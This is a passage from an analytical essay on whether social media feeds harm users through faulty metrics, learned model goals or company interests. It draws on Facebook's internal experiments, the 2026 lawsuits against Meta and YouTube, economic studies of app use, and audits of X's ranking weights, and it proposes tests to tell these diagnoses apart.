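It is hard to prove that a firm is getting what it wants at its users' expense. A profitable company with a harmful feed may be making money in spite of the harm, as Facebook apparently did with clickbait. A critic needs evidence that the harmful feed makes more money than a less harmful one the company could have run, and ideally that the people in charge knew this when they chose it.

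### What a minute is worth

Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, and most other large feeds depend on it too. What a feed earns from one user is the product of three numbers:

R = T × a × p

Here T is the time the user spends, in minutes, a is the number of ads per minute, and p is the average price advertisers pay per ad shown. Suppose the calm feed shows one ad a minute. At 30 minutes a day, a user sees 10,950 ads a year, so yearly earnings of $50 come to just under half a cent per ad.

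The angry feed keeps people for 40 minutes and would earn about $67 if advertisers paid the same price there. The $58 in version two implies that they pay 13% less, and the $44 in version one that they pay 34% less. The company breaks even at a 25% discount, which exactly offsets the extra third of time people spend. The same feed, with the same effects on users, could therefore be profitable for one company and a mistake for another, depending only on how much advertisers dislike appearing next to arguments.

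All three numbers can rise at users' expense. T counts a minute that someone regrets the same as a minute they would happily spend again. Raising p usually takes better targeting, which requires personal data that users might rather keep private. More ads per minute make the feed worse for almost everyone, and the main restraint on the company is that people leave. But a company that wants money will sometimes accept lower engagement to get it. Suppose users spend 40 − 10a minutes a day on the app. With one ad a minute, they stay for 30 minutes and see 30 ads. With two, they stay for only 20 minutes but see 40 ads, so the company earns more even though people use the app less.

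Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked internal report obtained by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Those users had a worse experience, yet Facebook made more money from them, possibly because people who must scroll further to find something interesting see more ads. Facebook kept its ranking anyway, presumably because it expected a worse feed to drive people away eventually. If so, the company's long-run interest matched its users' interest, even though the worse feed raised short-run revenue.

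### The ranking that cost Facebook visits

The strongest evidence of a conflict would be a company rejecting a less harmful ranking because it made people use the app less. Facebook came close to this in 2020, after its surveys had shown how often users called its most widely seen posts "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how its engineers responded to the survey results.

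A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then used it to demote those posts in the feed. People saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls these visits "sessions", and its executives watch the number of sessions closely. An internal summary, which the reporters read, described the results as good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first, but it didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

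Facebook knew about the harm here and had a replacement ranking that did what its engineers wanted. The engineers had measured the drawback of that ranking, and they gave that drawback as their reason for trying something else.

Still, the episode isn't conclusive. Roose and colleagues don't say how far sessions fell or how long the test ran, and fewer sessions don't necessarily mean less profit. The stronger demotion might have paid for itself within a couple of years, as Facebook's measures against clickbait seem to have done. If so, Facebook misjudged its own interests, and the case is an example of a faulty metric.

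Users were also rating the posts' effect on the world, not on themselves, and someone can enjoy a post and still think it does harm. The conflict may therefore have been mainly between Facebook and everyone else. The term "misaligned principal" covers that kind of conflict, but it is not what most people mean when they say that a feed exploits its users.

Facebook did adopt the weaker version, so it was willing to reduce harm as long as people kept opening the app. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the reporters that the company never changes the feed "solely" because of time spent, and that their sources had no power to make decisions. His first claim could be true even if time spent decided this case.

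Engagement does not explain every change Facebook turned down. Roose and colleagues report that policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news. Two people familiar with the discussions said the executives feared the notices would go disproportionately to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Facebook also limited a detector for "hate bait" (posts that provoke floods of hateful comments) to groups, after its policy team concluded that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed both accounts, saying that the notices had worked less well than hoped and that the detector could punish publishers for what their followers wrote. If the insiders are right, Facebook was also trying to avoid a political fight, an aim that engagement metrics do not measure.

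### What the unsealed documents add

Lawsuits have since made many more internal documents public. Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments in the United States are suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, over harm to young users. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of the passages that reporters have quoted.

Internal Meta documents show that the company sought young users. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that a 2016 email, now an exhibit in the federal litigation, gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". In another email from that period, listed among the exhibits by The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled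 about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes a 2018 document about the need to "bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

Such goals make it hard to claim that long sessions were an accident. But newspapers and television channels also want people's time, and trying to win teenagers would be harmless if the product were good for them. The more damaging documents are about what the company did when it had reason to think the product wasn't good for them.

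In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the school districts' allegation that Meta then shut the research down. Meta has said that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and report accordingly. But Meta could have run a better study if it badly wanted to know the answer.

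TechStory, a minor outlet, reported on the school districts' brief in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2025). According to its account, Meta considered making all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in 2019 to protect them from unwanted messages. Its growth team warned that engagement would fall sharply, and Meta put the change off until 2024. If the account is accurate, Meta faced the same choice as in the "bad for the world" experiment and this time took years to accept the safer option. The decision did not involve ranking, however. A firm can be a misaligned principal in the way it designs accounts or notifications even when its ranking metric is sound.

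Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* describes reports by four experts for the plaintiffs, part of a 5,807-page filing. The experts concluded that the companies knew their platforms were addictive and continued to put engagement before safety. In the most quoted line, a Meta researcher said that Instagram "is a drug". This shows what one employee thought, but it provides little evidence about how many users were harmed or whether the company's executives agreed.

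### What the juries decided

K.G.M. v. Meta was the first of these cases to reach a Los Angeles jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom her lawyers call Kaley, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

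The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to AP (2026), Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed within a week.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that the total reached $942 million after a second phase, and that the court ordered Meta to introduce age verification and time limits. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October has little bearing on feeds, because it came from a separate lawsuit about what Facebook had told users about data privacy and hate speech.

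The next big trial ended in a settlement before a verdict. A coalition of states began presenting its case against Meta in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced the settlement eight days later. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, gives the maximum payment as $17 billion, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion. Texas seems to account for the difference, since it is on Meta's list of participants but not on California's and reportedly made its own deal for about $1 billion. Meta will pay roughly $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, News From The States reports, and the court still had to approve the terms.

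Later test cases in Los Angeles also ended without verdicts. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Two more teenagers settled with all four companies. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta reached its last agreement with them after jury selection had begun. Snap settled a few days later, on 2 November. Meta paid the two teenagers a combined $7 million, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Morris counts about 9,800 personal injury cases still pending against the four companies. A company may settle because its defence is weak, but it may equally settle to avoid the cost of a trial and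 the risk of an unfriendly jury.

Much therefore depends on the K.G.M. verdict, but the jury decided a narrower question than the one critics of ranking ask. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Even a purely chronological feed can scroll forever, so the jury could find these features negligent without deciding whether the ranking system chose bad posts, what metric it was raising or what the model had learned.

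Kaley's lawyers also didn't have to prove that social media was the only or main cause of her troubles, just that it was a substantial factor. Even a well-meaning company can be negligent, because negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The punitive finding goes further, because California law requires clear and convincing evidence of something worse than carelessness. The verdict is therefore some evidence about how Meta and YouTube treated a young user's interests, but it tells us very little about how their metrics differed from their aims.

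### The companies' defence

Meta's first defence is that the harm is unproven. It argued that Kaley's difficulties had other sources, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. After the verdict it repeated that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media. According to its records, Kaley had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of one minute a day since the feature's launch.

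These points are reasonable when applied to one person, but they matter less for the company's wider conduct, because a product can harm many people on average even when nobody can say whether it harmed any particular one. The evidence on average effects is also less one-sided than the lawsuits suggest, and a company that keeps an engaging feature is not always choosing the more harmful option. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes an experiment during the 2020 election in which researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by almost a third, but the users also knew less about the news and were no less polarised.

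Zuckerberg's defence was that people use a product more when it is better. In a deposition quoted by Fortune (2026), he conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals", but said that the company had focused on other metrics since 2017. In Los Angeles, Kaley's lawyer showed jurors later "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Daily Journal reports that Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable.

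If Meta wants to give people something valuable and uses time spent as a stand-in, as Zuckerberg claims, then its aim matches its users' interest, and any harm comes from an imperfect metric. We can test this claim by checking whether people who spend more time on an app value it more, and by looking at what the company does when time and value conflict. The 2020 experiment on "bad for the world" posts is awkward for Zuckerberg on the second test, although his defence was about what users value for themselves.

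### Do people want the time they spend?

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested the link between the time people spend on apps and the value they get from them. They studied about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and gave some of them an app to limit their own future use of social media and other tempting apps. These participants weren't paid to use less, but the limits cut their use of the targeted apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who were fully happy with how much they used these apps would have had no reason to restrict themselves.

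Allcott and colleagues also paid some participants to cut down for three weeks. These people kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. The researchers then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

If advertisers pay the same for those minutes as for any others, nearly a third of a feed's advertising revenue comes from time that users would rather not have spent, which would be a large conflict of interest. But the same estimate implies that more than two-thirds of use has some other explanation, so Zuckerberg's proxy is still useful. The 31% depends on the study's model, and the study did not vary how the apps ranked posts. People also struggle to limit television and snacks, so blaming ranking would require evidence that self-control problems are worse on an engagement-ranked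 feed than on a plainer one.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different reason why use can be a poor guide to value. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If their peers stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual logic of economics, the apps are worth at least that much to them. But when the researchers asked about a deactivation that included the other students too, the average student was willing to pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

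Both answers can be sincere. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip, but would miss much less if everyone else left too. People may therefore use an app every day, refuse to give it up for $50 and still wish it did not exist. What people lose by leaving depends on what others do, not on self-control, so time limits would not help much.

Students are not typical users, and older people who use Facebook to follow their grandchildren might answer differently. The result also doesn't show that the ranking model is to blame, because a popular app with a chronological feed could trap people in the same way. But it does undermine the inference from "people use it" to "people are better off with it", which Zuckerberg's defence depends on. A company in this situation has little reason to free its users, since each will keep coming back as long as the others do.

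### Would subscriptions or rivals bring the interests together?

If advertising creates the conflict, charging users might remove it. A Netflix engineer has argued that subscriptions align a company's interests with its customers', because a subscriber pays the same for ten hours as for a hundred and will cancel if the service stops being worth the money.

In the earlier table from Kleinberg and colleagues' model of tempting content, the user's benefit fell from 10 to 6 and then to 1 as the feed became more tempting, and a firm paid per post preferred the most tempting feed. Suppose instead that the firm shows no ads and charges a subscription equivalent to 2 per session. Nobody would pay that for a benefit of 1, so the firm has to offer a better feed. But a user who gets 6 will renew just as a user who gets 10 will, so the firm gains from providing the feed worth 10 only if it can then raise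 its price.

Subscriptions align a firm's interests with its users' only if people cancel when they should. Many forget, and habitual use can bring in subscription fees as well as advertising money. A subscription company also cannot directly measure how much users benefit, so it may use hours watched to predict who will renew and end up with the same engagement metric. It can also sell ads, as Netflix has done on a cheaper plan since 2022. And subscriptions do not protect bystanders, since someone who enjoys election misinformation may pay for more of it.

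Another difficulty is that a social network loses part of its value with every friend who will not pay. This makes the argument weaker for Instagram than for Netflix, where a film is just as good if the neighbours have not subscribed.

Another explanation for bad feeds is that their owners face too little competition. A firm can show more ads, collect more data and neglect quality without losing users if they have nowhere else to go. The US Federal Trade Commission made a version of this argument in its antitrust case against Meta. In November 2025, federal judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly, largely because he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors.

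Data on teenagers' phone use support his view that Meta has rivals for people's time. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* summarises a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that covered 1,803 young Android users. Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of their social media time. A two-hour daily limit on those apps alone would have affected 7.7% of the users, compared with 63.1% for a limit covering all five platforms studied. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in the social media lawsuits, but they agree with Meta that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

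Competition of this kind may make feeds worse. If people pick an app in an idle moment, they pick the most tempting one, so a company that makes its feed calmer loses their time to companies that don't. Competition would help users more if they compared apps as they compare banks, by thinking about which one serves them best over a year. The students' answers suggest that they rarely do this because a better app is of little use to someone whose friends are all on the old one. A company can therefore face plenty of competition for users' idle moments but very little over which app serves them best in the long run.

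### Indifference as a rival label

Facebook's feed could promote posts that were bad for the world without anyone at the company wanting that, though the term "misaligned principal" may suggest an intent to harm people. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, has a category that seems to fit better. "Willful indifference" covers cases in which the creators of an AI system knowingly allow it to cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence.

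But "misaligned principal" describes a conflict of interests, while "willful indifference" means that the people running the firm knew about a harm and did little about it. A company might profit for years from a harm that nobody there had noticed. Its interests would conflict with its users', but it would not be willfully indifferent. Or its managers might know that a metric hurts users, fail to notice that it also loses the firm money, and leave it alone because they do not care. They would be indifferent, but the fault in the feed would be outer misalignment.

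Critch and Russell's category helps critics in practice because they don't have to prove that the harm was profitable. Internal emails are better evidence of what people knew than of what a different feed would have earned. But it is hard to decide whose knowledge counts, because a company with tens of thousands of employees can have researchers who understand a harm and executives who have never read their reports.

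Testimony in the school districts' brief, as KOAA quotes it, could support a charge of either wilful indifference or neglect. One passage describes a company whose staff "knew the negative externalities" were falling on teenagers and kept their focus on growth. If accurate, that is wilful indifference. But Brian Boland, a former vice-president who resigned in 2020, said of user safety, "It's not something they think about." Never thinking about a harm is neglect, which is bad enough, but it is different from weighing the harm and deciding to let it happen.

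The K.G.M. jury had to consider a similar distinction. Under California law, "malice" includes despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety, even without intending to injure them, which is close to Critch and Russell's idea. Jurors could base their finding on that kind of malice, or on oppression or fraud, without calculating whether a safer Instagram would have made Meta less money.

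## How to tell the diagnoses apart

Identifying which link in the chain failed requires evidence that the Los Angeles jurors did not need, including how much money a less harmful feed would have made. The four tests below distinguish diagnoses that look the same to a user. They assume the feed is already known to cause harm.

| Test | Question | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
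| Metric test | Does the harmful ranking score higher on the metric than a less harmful one? | A randomised comparison of the two rankings | The company, and outsiders in part if it publishes its weights |
| Long-run test | Does the harmful ranking serve the firm's aim over months or years? | Long experiments that track retention and revenue | The company |
| Knowledge test | Does the firm keep the ranking once it knows about the harm? | Dated memos, test results and launch decisions | The company, former employees and sometimes courts |
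| Persistence test | Does the behaviour continue after the metric changes? | Repeated checks on the model as it trains on the new metric | The company |

### What each test can settle

If the harmful ranking scores higher on the metric than a less harmful one, the harm is not inner misalignment, because training rewarded that behaviour. If it scores lower, the model may have learned another goal, or it may just be forecasting badly. The comparison has to use what people actually did, not the model's forecasts. The system sorts posts by those forecasts, so they are always highest for the posts at the top of the feed.

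A poor choice of alternative can make the metric test misleading. Researchers often compare a ranked feed with a chronological one because users can switch between them, but most ranked feeds beat a chronological one on engagement. The ranked feed should instead be compared with an equally well-tuned ranking that contains fewer of the harmful posts. The comparison should also measure engagement over the same time span as the training metric. If a company trains its model on immediate reactions and the angry feed gets more of them, the model is doing what it was trained to do, and a loss of visitors six months later should be attributed to the metric.

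The long-run test then separates the other two diagnoses. If a ranking improves the metric but costs the firm money over two years, the diagnosis is outer misalignment. If it improves the metric and makes the firm money but still leaves users worse off, the firm is a misaligned principal. Large companies can run such tests. Twitter kept a control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a purely chronological feed, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

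Outsiders have only indirect evidence. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually chose with those based on what they ideally wanted. People found the second kind less tempting, but it left them more willing to pay for the service and more inclined to use it again. This gives a company a reason to doubt its engagement figures, though an inclination to return is weaker evidence than a year of visits.

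The long-run test can go wrong if the experiment is too short, as Facebook's year-long notifications trial showed. It can also miss changes in what creators post. A company that gives a calmer feed to 1% of its users learns how those users react to existing posts, but not what people would post if everyone had the calmer feed.

A firm's managers and shareholders may also want different things. Suppose a ranking raises usage by 2% this quarter and lowers it by 3% two years later. That serves a product manager with a quarterly target but not a shareholder who plans to hold the stock for a decade. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) notes that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage and that investors reward companies for large audiences, so this conflict is probably common. An analyst should therefore say whose aim the metric fails. For the shareholder,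 the manager's ranking is a case of outer misalignment, and the problem lies with the manager as well as the metric.

For the knowledge test, a company's actions are better evidence than its statements. Executives have reason to call a profitable harm an honest mistake, and to avoid looking incompetent they may call a mistake a deliberate trade-off. But we learn little about a company's priorities when it removes a harm without giving up anything it values. Facebook's choice about posts that were "bad for the world" was informative because the stronger remedy reduced the number of visits. A firm that keeps a bad ranking does not necessarily prefer it, since it may have nothing better to replace it with.

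The persistence test is the easiest to get wrong. The metric affects a model only through training, so a frozen copy will behave as before even after the company changes the metric. The test should instead measure how much training on the new metric it takes to end the behaviour. A company that retrains every night may remove a persistent behaviour before anyone has measured it. To detect it, the company would have to save copies of the model during retraining and test each one.

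The test would also need a fresh model trained only on the new metric. If the fresh model promotes angry posts too, the new metric or the data still favours them, and the old model's behaviour is no particular evidence about its goals. Angry posts can also stay in a feed for reasons outside the model. Creators may keep writing them out of habit, and users may still follow accounts they found through the old ranking.

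### Two audits of X

X's "For You" feed is a good case for trying the tests because researchers have audited it repeatedly and the company published ranking weights in 2023 and 2026.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users, recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they followed. Participants also said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model labelled the posts for the same 19 values.

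The researchers looked only at posts from followed accounts and checked which ones X promoted into "For You". They then compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by how strongly a person held each value and one by how much the algorithm promoted posts expressing it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the algorithm's choices among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. People had picked accounts that broadly suited them, and X then tended to promote the posts that suited them less. This effect is weak on average and differs by party, with a correlation of −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans,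 so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Members of both parties mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way (−0.07, against 0.06 for Republicans). Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total score if all other engagement had been likes, and about half if it had been reposts. With the weights of August 2026, the range drops to between 27% and 42%.

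This explanation rests on little data. The personal engagement figures come from 961 events by 149 people, and only about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. Nobody outside X knows whether the 2023 weights were still in use in late 2024. Musk promised in 2023 to keep the published code up to date, but X did not, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary, goes too far in saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In this study, that was not true of likes or reposts.

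An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users more directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, mixed the two sets, and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological feed's, and the ranked feed's political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

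Both audits found that the ranking serves people badly on politics, but Milli and colleagues' result suggests that it may do no harm, or a little good, elsewhere. They asked whether people want to see the posts, which is also closer to users' interest in a feed. Someone who values caring may still want to read about cruelty, and Epstein told 404 Media that a feed matched to people's values could become an echo chamber. But Milli and colleagues' sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and what people say they want to see may differ from what is good for them.

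Both audits compare the two ends of the chain, what users care about and what the feed shows them, so neither can show which link in between has failed. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the values study, says that platforms "misinterpret" angry engagement as a desire for more of the same. That is a wrong-metric diagnosis, but his data would look the same if X understood the anger and wanted the traffic.

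### X under the four tests

Hostile posts probably do well on X's metric, because they attract replies and replies carry a high weight, but the direct evidence is incomplete. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal tests, which found that people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. The relevant comparison, though, is with a ranked feed that demotes hostile posts. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, in which demoting hostile partisan posts on X did not reduce likes and shares. X could check its logs to see whether demoting these posts reduces replies. If it does, the feed with hostile posts still scores higher on the weighted total. If it doesn't, X was serving hostile posts for no gain on its own metric, which would point to poor forecasts.

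The long-run test is hard to apply to X because it is unclear what the company is trying to achieve. techbird365's *Elon Musk Says X Algorithm Open-Source from Next Week* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, gives X's guiding metric as "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time that people don't later regret spending. If X is really pursuing that, a feed that draws people into quarrels they regret fails by the company's own standard, and the fault is outer misalignment.

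However, X's published formula has no term for regret. The closest is a penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested". Mick, an outsider who reads X's code releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that this penalty rose from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 by December, when a like was worth 0.708. One expected "not interested" therefore cancels nearly 79 expected likes. That is consistent with an attempt to reduce regret, but a person can regret an hour of arguing without ever pressing "not interested".

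X may also want something other than satisfied users or money. Musk said that buying Twitter "is not a way to make money", according to Bullock and Korinek in Brookings' *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022). If he wanted political influence, a feed that favoured his side would serve its principal even if it lost money. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that "For You" showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than their "Following" feed did, and showed right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. Wiedemann, in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions of the code favoured Musk's own posts.

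But the tilt existed before Musk bought the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, published the year before the purchase, found that ranking favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A plain engagement metric could produce this if right-leaning posts provoke more replies, so the tilt alone is poor evidence of what Musk wants. None of these studies measured X's revenue or retention, so they give no result for the long-run test.

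X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, made an admission that bears on the knowledge test. Responding the day after Epstein and colleagues' paper appeared, he said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. He also said that in July 2026 the company multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that ragebait fell about tenfold. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his post.

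The diagnosis depends partly on when X learned of the problem, and Bier gave no date. If X discovered it in June and fixed it in July, the firm corrected a metric error. If its staff had known since 2023, X kept a harmful ranking for three years, and the diagnosis depends on why. In January 2026 Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and in need of "massive improvements", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). That shows he knew it had faults, but not that he knew about this one. Bier also didn't say what the change cost. If people used X as much as before, the company gave up nothing, and the decision reveals little about whether it would sacrifice revenue to reduce ragebait.

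Bier's claim also bears on the persistence test. A tenfold fall within weeks would mean that the feed had promoted ragebait because of how the formula counted replies. Nobody has confirmed the fall, and in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, a reporter covering the values study described a feed full of right-leaning trolls. But one person's feed is no better evidence than one executive's post. Repeating the AI-agent audit published in June 2026, just before the change, would be a cheap way to check whether the fall happened.

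Even a confirmed fall would be weak evidence about the network's goals. X applies the weights outside the network, so changing a weight reorders the feed immediately, without retraining. The result would show only that the network's forecasts did not counteract the new weights.

Changing the weights can also fail to remove a harm for a reason unrelated to learned goals. Li and Gao simulated Twitter's 2023 ranking system, calibrated the simulation on posts about the 2024 American election, and tried different weights. They measured how much exposure went to tweets linking to low-credibility websites. The new weights either changed that exposure little or increased it, because the score still lets many likes make up for a lack of replies.

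Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the total for low-credibility tweets and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. If a tweet of each kind draws 100 reactions, and every reaction that isn't a reply is a like worth 0.5, the low-credibility tweet scores 479 under the old weights, which is 73% of the high-credibility tweet's 653. Under the new weights it scores 199, which is 77% of the other's 259, so the cut slightly helps the less credible tweet relative to the other.

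So the change that should reduce quarrels may help misinformation. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, while Epstein and colleagues treat many replies as a sign of confrontation, and both are right about some replies. The new metric scores low-credibility tweets slightly higher, relative to credible ones, than the old metric did. An auditor who saw these tweets persist after X cut the weight might therefore mistakenly suspect that the model was still ranking by the old metric.

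The evidence shows that X's ranking did not give people the political posts they said they wanted, at least in the periods the audits covered. Inner misalignment is also an unlikely explanation, because the network only forecasts reactions and the published weights are enough to account for the pattern. The network may still have made bad forecasts for some users or topics. It is still unclear whether the feed used a faulty metric or did what X wanted. That depends on what X's aims were, what it would have given up by using a calmer ranking, and when its managers found out about the harm.

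### Misaligned with whose goals?

Some disputes about X would continue even if the company released all of this evidence, because people measure the feed against different goals. Bullock and Korinek distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, in which its conduct benefits society. They judged that Twitter's feed seemed directly aligned, since it was very effective at keeping people engaged, but that it still harmed society, much as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

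Their distinction separates the operator's goals from everyone else's, but their conclusion that the feed is directly aligned needs more evidence. Keeping people engaged shows that the feed raises its metric, which is direct alignment only if the operator wanted engagement. YouTube's ranking was very effective at collecting clicks before 2012, but the company replaced it because clicks were not serving its aim. A feed can have excellent engagement figures and still fail both its operator and society.

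Others object to calling such a feed misaligned. They argue that companies build tools to serve their own purposes, including profit, and that a feed that does so is working as expected. Calling it misaligned wrongly suggests a malfunction and encourages engineers to repair a system that works. Defenders of the broader usage can reply that AI alignment was supposed to make these systems good for people in general, and that a definition abandons this goal if it counts a system as aligned whenever the harm it does is profitable.

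If X's feed makes money from quarrels, Bullock and Korinek would call it socially misaligned, and the objectors would call it aligned with its owner. The term "misaligned principal" keeps what is right in both positions, because it places the fault in the firm's relationship with the people its feed affects rather than in the model. The term is less useful when users and society want different things. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in their study by what users said they wanted, this reduced hostility, mostly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, which users may be content with even though society has reason to want something else.

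### Labels that change and labels that combine

The diagnosis of a feed can change over time even if the code doesn't. Suppose a company wants to please its users and counts replies because it believes people reply to what they enjoy. In March its researchers find that many of the replies are angry. In June they test a replacement that users prefer. In September the executives reject it because it would reduce advertising revenue.

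Until March this is outer misalignment, because the metric does not serve the company's own aim. The label still fits after the March findings, while the company looks for an alternative. In September the executives turn down the replacement because they put revenue ahead of pleasing users. The metric now matches what the company wants, and the company has become a misaligned principal. If the executives had turned the replacement down because they misread the test, the diagnosis would still be outer misalignment.

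The label can also change in the other direction. In version two of the earlier example, the angry feed earned $8 more per user each year than the calm one, or $800 million more from 100 million users. If advertisers leave, or if lawsuits like those that produced the American verdicts become frequent, the extra costs may pass $800 million. The angry feed would then be less profitable than the calm one, and the diagnosis would change from a conflict between the firm and its users to a wrong metric, because the ranking would harm both. Shareholders who had been content with the ranking would want it replaced.

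Several gaps can contribute to one harm, and a company could estimate their sizes by closing them one at a time. Suppose users rate its present feed 4 out of 10. Forecasting the same metric more accurately raises the rating to 4.5, so the model accounts for half a point of the loss. Ranking by yearly earnings instead of daily minutes then raises it to 5.5, so the metric accounts for one point. Finally, ranking by what users say afterwards raises it to 7, so the conflict of interest accounts for one and a half points.

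These shares are rough because they depend on the order of the corrections, since accurate forecasts do more good when they serve a better metric, and because no company can rank posts directly by yearly earnings. But the exercise shows that Bier's account of X is incomplete. If ragebait fell tenfold, we could estimate how much of it came from the old formula. To divide that harm between a mistaken metric and a conflict of interest, we would also need to know whether X earned more or less after the change.

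## What each diagnosis implies for fixes

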